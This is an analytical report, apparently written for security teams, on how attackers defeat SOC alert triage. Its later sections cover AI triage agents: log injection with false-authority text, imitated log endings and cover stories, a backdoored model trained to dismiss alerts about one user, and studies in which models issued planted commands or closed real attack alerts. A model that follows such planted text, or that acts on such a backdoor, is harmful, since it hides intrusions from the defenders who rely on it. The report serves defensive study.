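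Reading alerts in order of arrival and discarding none doesn't help. After one day of flooding, 2,100 alerts are unread, and one that arrives that evening waits more than five days. The backlog remains even if the attacker stops, because the team already couldn't keep up with the ordinary 500 alerts.

Sorting by severity works only if the induced alerts look less severe than the real one. If the attacker imitates severe attacks, the false alarms can take up all 400 readings. Merging related alerts is more promising. If software merges the 2,000 induced alerts into 20 incidents, the team has 520 items to read and the chance of reading the real alert recovers to 77%. But Patton and colleagues describe floods that vary the source addresses and signatures, and those would be harder to merge.

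Floods of alerts can also leave lasting gaps. Ndichu and colleagues report that overloaded analysts adopt blanket suppression rules, skim by severity and rely too much on the tools' severity scores, which creates blind spots that skilled attackers can exploit. If nobody removes a suppression rule after the flood, the attacker can return and use the kind of activity for which the rule still suppresses alerts.

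### What limits an AI agent during a flood

A triage agent can read all 2,500 alerts. In Canale's experiments, language models took 0.9 to 6.1 seconds and cost $0.0008 to $0.009 per alert. At those rates, the day's alerts would cost $2 to $22.50, and even the slower model would finish in a little over four hours.

A flood at Stick's speed of 225 alarms a second would require about 1,370 simultaneous calls to the slower model and cost roughly $7,300 an hour. Few SOCs would send every raw alarm to a model, though. In Canale's simulated company, other software reduced 4,732 signals a day to 85 alerts before any reached the model.

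Agents that search for evidence need more computation. The five designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested used between 5,075 and 33,438 tokens per alert. Tokens are the short pieces of text by which providers measure and charge for a model's work, and providers commonly limit how many a customer can use per minute. Under a hypothetical limit of one million, the design that used the fewest tokens could process 197 alerts a minute, and the one that used the most could process 30. Any alerts beyond that must wait, unless the SOC drops them or sends them to people.

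Canale compared similar choices for overloaded detectors, which run before the model. Queueing events lost none of them but left the detectors hours behind. Dropping events caused the detectors to miss attacks in proportion to the number of events dropped. Discarding only the least useful kinds of log preserved detection, so it helps for a SOC to decide before a flood which kinds it can do without.

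An attacker can also make each investigation more expensive. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) considers an attacker who controls some of the material an agent reads, such as documents, database records and error messages, and uses it to inflate the agent's token use. The attack succeeds even if the agent completes its task, because the extra cost is harmful. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) collects measurements from earlier studies, which range from 6–7 times the normal token use in a realistic deployment to 658 times the normal output in long chains of tool calls. The studies used different measures and tested general-purpose agents, so the figures do not apply to a SOC.

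*Bounded Autonomy* proposes setting spending limits outside the model, where the attacker's material cannot change them. In a SOC, such a limit would need a rule for investigations that reach it before they are finished. If the agent closed those alerts, an attacker could get an alert closed by making its investigation exceed the limit. Escalating them instead avoids this but adds to the analysts' work.

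The analysts' queue is therefore likely to fill up before the computing budget runs out. Suppose an escalated alert takes four times as long as a first look, so the team with time for 400 first looks a day can instead handle 100 escalations. An agent that escalates 10% of alerts sends them 50 when there are 500 alerts and 250 when there are 2,500. The second figure could well be higher, since the attacker designed the induced alerts to resemble attacks. The SOC could set the agent to close more alerts, but the agent would then also be more likely to close the one about the real attack.

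Stick, Snot and squealing date from 2001, so they are no evidence of whether attackers now use AI to generate noise.

### Making a rule too common to count

False alarms can also help an attacker when nobody is short of time. If a system weights signals by rarity, triggering a rule repeatedly lowers the weight of its signals. A signal with a score of 0.8 has a weight of 0.67 if its rule fires twice a day, but only 0.08 if it fires 90 times a day.

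The formula suggests that an attacker who triggers the rule 88 extra times a day could make it nearly useless before using the technique it detects. Canale observed this effect when harmless new software made the warning about unfamiliar programs less useful, but an attacker might find it harder to trigger a rule so often without revealing the intrusion.

A sudden rise from 2 firings a day to 90 is suspicious in itself, so a SOC can monitor each rule's firing rate and investigate a jump before the weighting takes effect. It can also keep a source of evidence that does not depend on rarity. Canale tried a classifier that examined the contents of each new program. Used alone, it found 95% of the attacks that the devalued warning had mostly missed. But when the harmless programs came from build tools missing from its training data, the classifier raised between 57 and 539 false alarms a day.

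### A loud attack that covers a quiet one

In a flood, most alerts are false. An attacker can instead distract defenders with a real attack that deserves a response. *RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) gives the example of an attacker who repeatedly tries wrong passwords on a database while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor. The login alerts keep the operators from noticing the temperature alarms. Huang and Zhu call such attacks informational denial of service because they use up the operators' attention.

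A flood of traffic may have distracted Sony's security teams in 2011, when intruders broke into the servers of its PlayStation Network. The traffic came from other attacks at about the same time, which were meant to make the network unavailable. *Kaz Hirai's letter to Congress in full* gives three possible reasons why Sony did not notice the intrusion at once: the intruders were skilled, they used a software vulnerability, and the security teams were busy defending against the traffic. Hirai, a senior Sony executive, told a congressional subcommittee that this was "all perhaps by design", but that Sony might never know whether the people behind the traffic were conspirators or had been duped into providing cover.

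The letter is a first-hand account, but Sony was explaining to Congress why it had responded slowly, so it had an interest in stressing how hard the intrusion was to detect. The letter is stronger evidence that the more visible attack kept staff busy than that anyone planned it as a distraction.

One defence is to keep some analysts away from the loud attack. In the earlier example, suppose all 2,000 induced alerts concern one group of web servers, and the team reserves 300 of its 400 daily readings for alerts about other systems. An alert about another system then has a 60% chance of being read, up from 16%. This defence fails if the quiet attack is on the same web servers.

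Huang and Zhu tested a more flexible version in simulation. Their software learned which categories of alert to make less noticeable, so that operators could finish examining one alert before another interrupted. This reduced the risk from these attacks by up to 20% compared with the default way of presenting alerts. They based the simulated operators on psychological findings about stress and attention, but did not measure how a real SOC team would perform. The most destructive simulated attacks also cost more than the attacker could bear, which suggests that cost limits the use of distractions.

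### Attacks that look like administration

Some attackers avoid suspicious programs by signing in with stolen accounts and using the administration tools already on the computers, which security staff call living off the land. An alert about this activity may be accurate and complete, yet fit both an attack and routine work.

Suppose 2% of alerts about a remote administration tool concern attacks, and the tool runs outside office hours in 60% of attacks and 50% of harmless cases. Running outside office hours then has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, so it raises the probability of an attack only from 2% to 2.4%. An agent could fill a long report with ten such details and still have very little evidence of an attack.

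According to *Cutting the Fuse* (2025), tools that rank alerts by how rare the events are often handle these attacks badly too, because legitimate commands have the same statistical profile whoever runs them. In Canale's tests on login records from Los Alamos, when testers playing attackers first logged in to a machine, their logins resembled millions of legitimate first-time logins. The signals for new pairs of user and machine fired 32,000 times a day.

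Attacks and harmless work may more rarely produce identical log lines. Ignoring timestamps and process numbers, Tsegai and colleagues found harmless log lines that matched those behind three of their 225 attack alerts. But almost all of those attacks were noisy website scans, not intruders with stolen accounts, and an analyst may be unable to tell which of two log lines is malicious even when they differ in some detail.

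Attackers can also hide a suspicious action inside a more ordinary one. Giovanni describes an attacker who searches for computers infected with a particular backdoor and adds enough irrelevant connection attempts that the detector labels the search a general port scan. Port scans are so common that staff who trust the label may never look at the traffic.

Defenders usually compare the activity with records that would explain it. If the administrator's work lacks a matching change request in 90% of attacks and only 10% of harmless cases, a missing request has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the probability of an attack in the example from 2.4% to about 18%. Canale's simulated SOC used rules of this kind. One fired when somebody used emergency access with no incident reported in the previous hour, and another fired when someone who was not on call used production systems at night.

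Such checks work only if the intruder cannot write to the record being checked. A change request is weak evidence if the stolen account can create one. A reason typed into the command is also weak evidence, because the intruder may have written it to mislead the analyst or the AI.

### Missing records and slow changes

An intruder with enough access can switch off sensors or delete their records. eWeek's *Sony Data Breach Was Camouflaged by Anonymous DDoS Attack* quotes Hirai as saying that the intruders at Sony deleted log files to hide the extent of their activity. A later search of the logs runs without error but finds nothing, as it would on a computer where nothing had happened.

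Records can be missing even if nobody deleted them. Giovanni complained that most detectors in 2001 started recording only after an alarm, so they had no record of how the intruder first got in.

The standard defence against deletion is to copy each record immediately to a separate system, where the monitored computer's administrators lack permission to change it. Sensors can also send regular signals, called heartbeats, whose absence can indicate that a sensor has stopped. Neither missing records nor missed heartbeats prove tampering, because laptops go offline for hours and log collectors fall behind. An analyst or agent therefore needs to know which records should exist for the period, not only which ones the search returned.

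Without disabling any sensors, an intruder can avoid alerts by gradually changing what counts as normal. Suppose a detector tracks how much data a service account reads and raises an alert when the amount exceeds the previous week's level by more than 20%. A sudden increase from 1 GB to 10 GB a day triggers an alert. If the attacker instead increases the amount by 15% a week, the account passes 10 GB a day in the seventeenth week without triggering one.

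In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied this kind of manipulation against a detector that learned the usual patterns of traffic in a large network. The simulated attacker added extra traffic while the detector was learning, so that it would accept wider variation. In one version, the attacker increased the extra traffic gradually over successive rounds of learning. Moderate amounts made a later attack much more likely to escape detection. The defence was to have the detector learn from statistics that a minority of extreme values can't easily shift, much as a median resists outliers better than an average.

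The problem had already occurred in practice. Giovanni recounts that operators of a detector from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory learned not to trust its statistical score after an intrusion began, because the detector gradually came to treat the intrusion as normal.

A SOC can keep an old baseline for comparison. In the example, a check against the level twelve weeks earlier would show a more than fivefold increase. But it would also raise an alert for every service that has legitimately grown, and someone would have to explain each one.

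Patience also helps the attacker when risk scores decay over time. In Canale's system, a score halves every six hours, so a signal of 0.67 falls to 0.04 after a day. An intruder who takes one suspicious step a day may never build up a high score. Slower decay would keep the evidence for longer, but when Canale lengthened the half-life from one hour to 24, false alarms rose from 9.7 to 120 a day. The benefit to a patient attacker is again an inference, because the experiment varied the decay rate rather than the attacker's pace.

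### Evidence that points at someone else

Finally, an attacker can try to get another group blamed. Patton and colleagues described the simplest method, forging the source address of packets so that one organisation appears to be attacking another. Requiring a complete handshake defeats most such forgeries, because the replies go to the forged address and the attacker never receives them. This check does not help if the attacker is working from a compromised computer at the innocent organisation.

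Files can also mislead investigators. Game Developer (2011) reports that investigators at Sony found a file named "Anonymous" on a breached server, containing the words "We are Legion", a slogan of the hacker group Anonymous. The group had earlier threatened Sony, which made the clue plausible. But any intruder could have created the file, so it proves neither that Anonymous was responsible nor that someone was trying to frame the group.

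The Olympic Destroyer malware, which disrupted computer systems at the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, is a clearer case. Some of its features pointed to Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea. Researchers at Kaspersky examined a record of how the program was built, which a developer's software had left in the file. The record matched one in Lazarus's malware but did not fit the program itself, so they concluded that somebody had copied it there as a false clue. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of attacks that included this one.

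The researchers exposed the forgery by checking the clue against a part of the program that the forger had not changed to match. Without such a check, similarity to a known group's malware is weak evidence of who wrote a program, because the group's enemies and imitators can obtain the same samples.

A SOC rarely needs to identify the attacker before it responds. For example, it can isolate an infected server regardless of who controls it. A wrong attribution does harm when it directs the rest of the investigation, such as when an analyst or agent searches only for the suspected group's known techniques. Blocking a forged source address can also cut off an innocent customer or supplier.

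## What happens when attackers write text that the AI will read as evidence?

Floods of alerts, distractions and missing records can mislead any defender. When a language model does the triage, an attacker can also write a message that the defender's own systems pass to the model.

Log injection means writing text into fields that a system logs, in order to steer a language model that later reads the log. For example, when someone visits a company's public website, the browser sends a short text called the user agent, which normally gives the browser's name and version. The visitor can replace it with any sentence, and the web server will copy that sentence into its log. Attackers can do the same with user names typed into a login form and many other fields. Log injection is a form of indirect prompt injection, in which instructions reach a model through the material it is processing rather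 than from its user.

Logs are an unusually easy channel for planted text. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page or document depends on somebody opening it with an AI tool. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that in a SOC, the defender records the attacker's text by design. One web request can carry both an attempted break-in and text that gives an innocent explanation for it. The SOC can't simply discard the log fields that contain this text, because the attacker's exact words are often the best evidence of what he tried to do. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls the attack passive because the text sits in storage until an analyst asks the model about the log.

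The model can't reliably distinguish the attacker's text from the SOC's. A triage system combines its own instructions, the alert and the log records into one sequence of tokens. It can put tags around the records, but an attacker can imitate the tags because they are text too. Programmers avoid a similar weakness in databases by sending commands and users' data separately, but language models have no separation that strict. Training makes them more likely to follow the SOC's instructions than the attacker's, but doesn't guarantee it.

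### Four kinds of planted text

Pandey and Bhujang tested how well this works on GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. They generated artificial logs of common attacks, such as password guessing and attempts to send commands to a database, and added text to one field that an outsider could have written. The text belonged to one of four classes:

- Direct commands tell the model to disregard its instructions and call the activity harmless.
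- False authority is text that claims to come from a SOC administrator or team leader who has already approved the activity.
- Imitated structure looks like the end of the log, followed by a finished verdict.
- Disguised commands are direct commands behind a label that makes them look like encoded data.

The model had to label a log as benign or malicious, summarise it, and recommend a response. An attack on a summary succeeded if the summary presented the planted claim as true, left out the malicious activity, or ended by describing the activity as harmless. An attack on a recommendation succeeded if the model advised doing nothing or argued against escalation.

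Pandey and Bhujang compared four setups. The first joined the fields together with no defence. The second marked each field with tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The third also removed suspicious phrases before the model read the log. The fourth used the marked fields and restricted the model's answer to a few permitted labels or prewritten sentences. Every combination of class, task and setup used 200 logs, 120 of them malicious.

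Direct commands never got the model to label a malicious log benign, with or without a defence, but they affected up to 15% of summaries and 9% of recommendations. Disguised commands failed in every task. These failures show that the model could easily recognise the attacks in the logs, so the planted text must be why the other two classes succeeded. The table gives the success rates for those two classes.

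| Task and planted text | No defence | Marked fields | Marked fields and filter | Marked fields and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label, imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
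| Recommendation, imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

The margin of error is 7 to 9 percentage points for most of these figures, so small differences mean little. Marking the fields cut the success rate of false-authority attacks in the labelling task from 68% to 15%, but it left three-quarters of the summaries vulnerable to attacks that imitated structure.

Fixed answers cannot undo a misreading, because they take effect only after the model has read the log. If planted text has led the model to read a database attack as an approved test, the model will still answer "benign". In the labelling task, false authority succeeded more often with fixed answers (33%) than with marked fields alone (15%). Pandey and Bhujang suggest that when fewer answers are permitted, the model's deference to the supposed administrator tips more decisions towards "benign", but they did not test this explanation.

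Summaries were the easiest target. Writing one involves choosing which evidence to mention and how serious to make it sound, so planted text can distort the result in more ways. In one case, the model described an unmistakable database attack in the log as routine application traffic. Such distortions are also hard to catch automatically. Without a defence, imitated structure corrupted 96% of the summaries, yet 0% had an explicit "benign" label. A monitor that searched for that label would have missed nearly all the successful attacks.

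Averaged over all attack classes and tasks, the success rate fell from 26.6% without a defence to 17.3% with marked fields, 13.2% with the filter and 11.8% with fixed answers. These averages overstate the defences' effectiveness because two of the four attack classes hardly worked even without a defence, and an attacker who knew this would not use them. If the SOC picks the best of these setups for each task and the attacker then picks the most effective class, the attacks still succeed on 17% of labels, 35% of summaries and 20% of recommendations.

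Pandey and Bhujang propose a different kind of check, which they did not evaluate. The model must cite the fields that support a verdict that an alert is harmless, and software tests whether they do. A SOC could then reject a verdict based on a user-agent field.

The experiment covers one older model that could not use tools, and its logs were artificial. A real agent could search for an approval that the planted text mentions and find that it does not exist, but it could also do more damage if the text misled it. Results for one model also may not carry over to the next. Pandey and Bhujang built a simple simulator from earlier studies of prompt injection, which predicted that direct commands would get 92% of malicious logs labelled benign in the undefended setup, but the real figure was 0%.

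### Other models, other success rates

Karanjai and colleagues found much higher attack success rates. They tested three commercial models on 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of which contained text planted to hide activity, create false alarms, extract information or take over the model's output. Without special defences, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. Input filters, stricter instructions and output checks together reduced this to 8.4%.

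One technique spreads the planted text over several log entries. A filter that examines one entry at a time finds only harmless fragments, but the model reads the entries together and can reassemble the message. The technique succeeded 76.4% of the time.

At the other extreme, the Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* reports that text planted in security logs succeeded against a log-summarising system in 362 of 2,250 runs (16.1%), across five open models and nine conditions. The system first retrieves the log entries that seem relevant to a question, so the attacker's text also has to be retrieved to have any effect. These studies use different models, texts and definitions of success, so none of their percentages is a general success rate for log injection.

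Planted text may also fail to reach the model. A SIEM can shorten, split or drop a field when it converts records into a common format. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster for the hacker conference DEF CON 34, catalogues which attacker-written fields survive ingestion into a production SIEM, then tests whether text in those fields steers the agents that read it.

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight newer models that could issue commands. They worked as debugging assistants for cloud systems, a different job from triage, but read logs in much the same way. The planted text looked like a repair instruction, often with a made-up reference to a company manual. Shah tested each model five times on each of 32 planted texts, using software that intercepted every command before it could run.

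The models issued the exact planted command in anywhere from 0% of trials (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B), with GPT-4o at 52.5%. When Shah told the models to report their findings and not carry out repairs, every model except Llama issued the command in less than 2% of trials, while Llama still issued it in 30%.

Models sometimes followed planted instructions that they had recognised as an attack. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the planted text in 80% of trials but issued the planted command in 8.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro once identified a command as suspicious and removed the address it would have sent data to, but issued the rest, which would have changed a setting on a production system.

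In Shah's test, Microsoft's commercial filter caught one of the 32 texts and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same texts when Shah submitted them without the surrounding log. Shah attributes this to the timestamps, service names and error messages, which make a planted instruction look like ordinary operational text. A SOC that tests a filter only with bare attack phrases could therefore greatly overestimate how well it works.

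### Cover stories

An attacker can try to mislead the model without giving it any instructions. One way is to plant a cover story, which is text that gives malicious activity a plausible innocent explanation, such as a maintenance ticket or an authorised repair.

Canale tested both approaches in the simulated company with two Google models, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and Gemini 4. For each alert, the model received up to 25 of the underlying events and some background, such as an employee's role and usual hours. Its instructions were to treat every field as untrusted data. The system closed any alert that the model called benign with a stated confidence of at least 70%.

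In the first test, the simulator added fixed texts, such as fake tool calls and instructions to call the activity harmless, to fields that an attacker can write to. Canale compared each attack with an otherwise identical one without the added text. Even with text in every such field of the attack's own events, flash-lite closed only one case because of it, and kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed no cases because of the added text.

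In the second test, another copy of flash-lite played an adaptive attacker. It wrote text for the fields an attacker controls, saw only the verdict, and tried again. Canale excluded the attacks that the models had already closed without any planted text.

| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks tested | 46 | 28 |
| Closed without planted text | 19 | 4 |
| Left for the attacker | 27 | 24 |
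| Of these, closed after one attempt | 22% | 17% |
| Closed within four attempts | 37% | 17% |
| Closed within eight attempts | 56% | not tested |

The successful texts were cover stories. In one, the attacker renamed a program so that its file path described a debugging session approved by the operations team. Others presented a command as a routine health check or gave a ticket number as the reason for using emergency access.

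Telling the model to treat fields as data does not help against a cover story, because the model already treats the story as data and errs by accepting it as true. A human analyst could make the same mistake. Both can avoid it by looking up the claimed ticket or approval in a record that the attacker cannot change.

A real attacker would rarely learn the verdict as directly as Canale's did, but might guess it from whether his access continued. The first-attempt figures of 22% and 17% don't depend on feedback, so they are probably a better guide to a single blind attempt. Each attempt is also risky for the attacker, because most (85% against flash-lite and 81% against Gemini 4) made the model call the case malicious.

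Some of the later successes may be due to luck. In the first test, about 10% of verdicts changed for reasons unrelated to the planted text. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of turning the verdict to benign, 57% of cases would be closed within eight attempts, almost exactly flash-lite's 56%. The AI misses the attack either way, but that result would then reflect repetition as much as the effect of the stories.

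Another comparison suggests that the stories do have some effect of their own. Canale replayed the attacker's texts against a small model given supervised training on triage. The model closed 28% of the attacks without planted text, 28% with the fixed texts, and 36% to 40% with the adaptive attacker's texts.

Canale also added a fixed rule outside the model, which let the model close an alert only if its stated confidence was at least 90% and the alert's risk score was below 0.9. The rule reduced the attacker's success rate from 56% to 30% against flash-lite (27 cases) and from 17% to 8% against Gemini 4 (24 cases). These percentages are rough because there were so few cases, and the drop for Gemini 4 is a difference of only two.

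Canale's results agree with Pandey and Bhujang's on the main point that open commands are weak and false explanations are stronger. They also give little reason to think newer models have solved the problem. With marked fields and a warning, false authority misled GPT-4o mini in 15% of labelling decisions. Despite a similar warning, cover stories misled the two Gemini models in 17% to 22% of cases at the first attempt. The two tests used different logs and texts, so they do not show that the newer models are worse.

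### Tampering with the model itself

An attacker who can change the model doesn't need to plant text in the logs. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) describes a hypothetical security team that runs its AI on its own computers because it is not allowed to send data to the cloud. The team switches to a version of its model that scores better on a security benchmark, but someone has trained that version to dismiss every alert about a user called Alice.

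To build such a model, they fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, by training them further on 1,000 short artificial alerts, 850 benign and 150 malicious. For the poisoned versions, they added 100 malicious alerts about Alice labeled "benign". They kept another 100 malicious alerts about her for testing.

| | Llama: overall accuracy | Llama: Alice's attacks called benign | Qwen3: overall accuracy | Qwen3: Alice's attacks called benign |
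|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 18.0% | 0% | 17.3% | 0% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 96% | 20% | 86% | 71% |
| Poisoned fine-tuning | 82.7% | 100% | 82.7% | 100% |

Karlsen and Eilertsen conclude that a poisoned model can appear greatly improved while having a complete blind spot. This is plausible, but their experiment is weaker evidence than the 100% result suggests. Since 85% of the ordinary alerts were benign, a model that labeled everything benign would have scored about 85%, more than the poisoned models did. The scores of 17.3% for the untuned Qwen3 and 82.7% for the poisoned models also add up to exactly 100%. That would happen if all three models were tested on the same alerts, and the untuned model labeled every alert malicious while the poisoned ones labeled every alert benign.

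Karlsen and Eilertsen do not report how the poisoned models judged malicious alerts about other people. Without those results, readers cannot tell whether poisoning made the models miss attacks involving Alice specifically or close every alert. The clean version of Qwen3 already missed 71% of the attacks involving her, so poisoning worsened an existing serious weakness in that model.

Tampering with the model and tampering with its input require different defences. Log injection requires the attacker to get suitable text into the evidence for each attack, and that text stays in the log, where an investigator can find it. A poisoned model can dismiss an attack whose log contains nothing unusual except the name that triggers the bias, but the attacker must first corrupt the training examples or persuade the SOC to install the model.

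Marking fields and filtering text do not protect against a poisoned model. The SOC has to control where its models and training data come from, and test each new version on known attacks. It should break down the results by user, device and type of attack, because a blind spot for one employee would barely change the overall average. Even then, the tests will detect the poisoning only if they happen to include the trigger.

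### Attempts outside the laboratory

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a malware sample that contained a command for any AI model examining it to ignore all earlier instructions. The command failed against the models the researchers tested. The sample looked like an isolated component or an experiment, and the researchers could only guess at the author's motives. Check Point's *AI Evasion* calls the sample the first documented case of malware that uses prompt injection to evade AI detection. In a comment carried by the AI Incident Database, Eli Smadja, a research manager at Check Point, called the malware naive but expected the methods to improve.

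Most of the later examples come from email. Cyber Security News' *New Gmail Phishing Attack Uses AI Prompt Injection to Evade Detection* describes messages from August 2025 that warned recipients about an expiring password and contained hidden text meant to confuse automated analysis. According to TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection in Email Phishing*, the text targeted AI triage in SOCs and could make a model reason at length, which might delay its verdict or make it wrong, though nobody observed these effects.

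In September 2025, a fake Booking.com invoice contained hidden text that told a language model to classify the message as benign. The hidden text also described the message as a standard invoice from a business partner. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* attributes the discovery to the security company StrongestLayer.

Some attackers plant text that contains no commands for the AI. IT Brew reports phishing messages padded with harmless text, including a sportswear newsletter and an entire romance novel, in a font too small for people to see. The senders apparently hope the harmless text will outweigh the malicious part. An expert who had seen a few dozen different examples in one week told the publication, "We did not see it work."

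*Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026), written for the email security company Sublime Security, reports that almost all the prompt injection the company had seen in real attacks by June 2026 was meant to get a benign verdict from AI security tools. Another Sublime Security article describes attacks on AI agents that manage mailboxes as mostly proof of concept. The company sells email protection, so its evidence is limited to email and it has a commercial interest in the threat.

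None of these reports documents a real attack that succeeded because planted text misled an AI analyst. That is weak evidence that no such attack has succeeded, because a SOC can't report an alert that its AI wrongly closed and no human read.

This weakness has appeared in real products. Conference Intel's *Read Between The Logs*, a summary of a conference talk, describes how researchers got planted text to Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's AI assistant for its cloud customers, through the user-agent field of a web request. Google fixed the fault after they reported it. Eye Security found that OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read its own logs to solve problems, copied text from outsiders' requests into those logs word for word. In Eye Security's test, the agent noticed the planted text and raised a warning. OpenClaw's developers have since fixed the fault.

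An instruction to a language model in a user-agent field is strong evidence of an attack, because a browser has no ordinary reason to send one. A SOC can therefore use a fixed rule to escalate the alert, whatever verdict the model reaches. The rule would catch clumsy commands like the one in the 2025 malware, but it would miss a cover story about a maintenance ticket, which looks like what administrators write every day.

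## How often do AI agents close real attacks, and why?

AI agents also close alerts about real attacks when nobody is trying to deceive them. In published tests, they missed between about 3% and 70% of these alerts. Much of the variation comes from what the agents could search, how readily they escalated, and what the testers counted as a miss.

### Five ways of investigating the same alerts

Tsegai and colleagues published a test called ALERT-BENCH in October 2026. They replayed four days of recorded company telemetry, including an attack, through a SIEM and sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which concerned the attack. An agent received one alert at a time and had to find everything else itself. It could look up other alerts by rule, machine and time, search the records for an address or user name, count alerts, and look for sudden spikes. It then closed or escalated the alert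 without seeing the correct answer.

Every agent used the same model, GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. They differed only in how they organised the investigation:

- Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and gives a verdict in a single pass.
- ReAct makes up to five searches and uses each result to choose the next.
- Self-Consistency runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict.
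- Self-Refine investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict.
- Chain-of-Verification investigates, writes questions to check its verdict, answers them and revises.

The table gives the results, including some counts calculated from the published rates. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 1 for a perfect system.

| Approach | Attack alerts closed (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) | F1 |
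|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 91 (40.4%) | 1 | 0.744 |
| ReAct | 116 (51.6%) | 15 | 0.625 |
| Self-Consistency | 122 (54.2%) | 3 | 0.622 |
| Self-Refine | 115 (51.1%) | 65 | 0.550 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 158 (70.2%) | 69 | 0.371 |

Direct-Prompt, the simplest approach, scored highest and cost least, at about 1.6 cents an alert. Chain-of-Verification used more than six times as many tokens and scored lowest. Direct-Prompt had a very high threshold for escalating alerts, so it sent analysts only one harmless alert but closed 91 attack alerts.

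GPT-4.1 itself could recognise most of these attacks. Tsegai and colleagues looked for the causes of the failures in the transcripts of all 6,235 investigations, then built a sixth design that used the same model and closed only 3.1% of the attack alerts.

### An empty search is taken for an all-clear

ReAct found no records for 70 of the 225 attack alerts and closed 69 of those 70 (98.6%). When at least one search returned records, it closed 47 of 155 (30.3%). Direct-Prompt closed 44 of the 55 attack alerts for which it found no records, and 47 of the other 170. So the two approaches wrongly closed the same number of alerts when they had records to read, and ReAct's 25 extra wrong closures all came from alerts for which it found no records.

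A search that finds nothing is evidence against an attack only if the attack would have left something for that search to find. Many of these alerts came from directory enumeration, in which an attacker's program requests hundreds of page names to see which ones exist. Each failed request can raise an alert. An agent that searches for the exact page name in an alert may find nothing, because the program tried that name only once. A search for the sender's address would return all of the program's requests. In a later test on different data, Tsegai and colleagues traced a missed attack to a similarly narrow search.

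Across the five approaches, agents closed 937 harmless alerts and 211 attack alerts after finding no records. Attacks made up 18.4% of these closures, about the same as their 18.0% share of the whole sample, so the empty searches gave the agents no reason to close the alerts.

The habit hardly showed in the results for harmless alerts, where finding records changed the closure rate by at most 2.8 percentage points.

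Searching more did not stop ReAct from closing real attacks. It escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. Part of this gap may exist because alerts with few related records are harder to judge anyway. Empty searches also don't account for most of the errors, since 391 of the 602 wrong closures came after at least one search had returned records.

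### Second thoughts made the verdicts worse

Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts during its review, correcting 16 mistakes and introducing 79 new ones. Chain-of-Verification changed 157, correcting 25 mistakes and introducing 132. Without their reviews, both approaches would have had an F1 of about 0.67.

The two reviews failed in different ways. Self-Refine mostly made the agent escalate more alerts, and the number of harmless ones it escalated rose from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification removed 54 attack alerts from those the agent had been about to escalate and added 53 harmless ones.

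The reviews also had few mistakes to correct, because about 91% of the first verdicts were right. Changing verdicts at random would have spoiled nearly ten for every one it corrected. The actual reviews spoiled about five for every one they corrected, so they were better than chance at finding mistakes but still far from good enough to be worth having.

One reason is that the reviews rarely gathered new evidence. Self-Refine made 74 of its 95 changes without retrieving more records. It reinterpreted the same evidence with its earlier reasoning still in its context.

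### Closing took no more work than escalating

An agent should ideally search more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating it, because a wrong closure may never get a second look. None of the five designs required this. Agents averaged between 0.86 and 1.25 times as many searches before closing as before escalating.

All agents except Direct-Prompt ran fewer searches that returned records before closing an alert than before escalating one. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 before closing and 1.24 before escalating. This partly repeats the finding about empty searches, since agents that close alerts after finding nothing will have run fewer searches that returned records. The total number of searches is more independent evidence that nothing in these designs made closing harder.

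### Most of the attack alerts were website scans

Of the 225 attack alerts, 126 came from directory enumeration and 94 from scans for weaknesses in WordPress, a common program for running websites. Only three came from scans of other services, and two from an attempt to gain administrator rights. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about stolen accounts, data theft or other quiet intrusions.

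Two detection rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the attack alerts in the sample and none of the harmless ones. A fixed instruction to escalate every alert from those two rules would have scored an F1 of 0.989, better than any of the five agents. It would do much worse at a real company, where broken links and search engines cause failed requests all day. ALERT-BENCH cannot show whether an agent can tell these harmless failed requests from an attacker's.

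Some of the closures may be defensible. Public websites receive scans constantly, and an analyst might well close an alert about one failed request. The labels record whether an alert belonged to an attack, which is slightly different from whether it deserved an analyst's time.

Direct-Prompt's 40.4% false-negative rate is measured per alert, so it is not the probability of missing an intrusion. All 225 alerts came from one attack scenario. Direct-Prompt closed 91 of them but escalated the other 134, which would have given analysts many chances to notice that someone was scanning the company's website.

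### Closed alerts and lost attacks

Canale counted both the alerts about real attacks that the model closed by mistake and the attacks it lost. In the simulated company, the model loses an attack when it closes every alert about it, so analysts never see the attack. If an attack raises three alerts and the model closes two, that counts as two mistakes but no lost attack.

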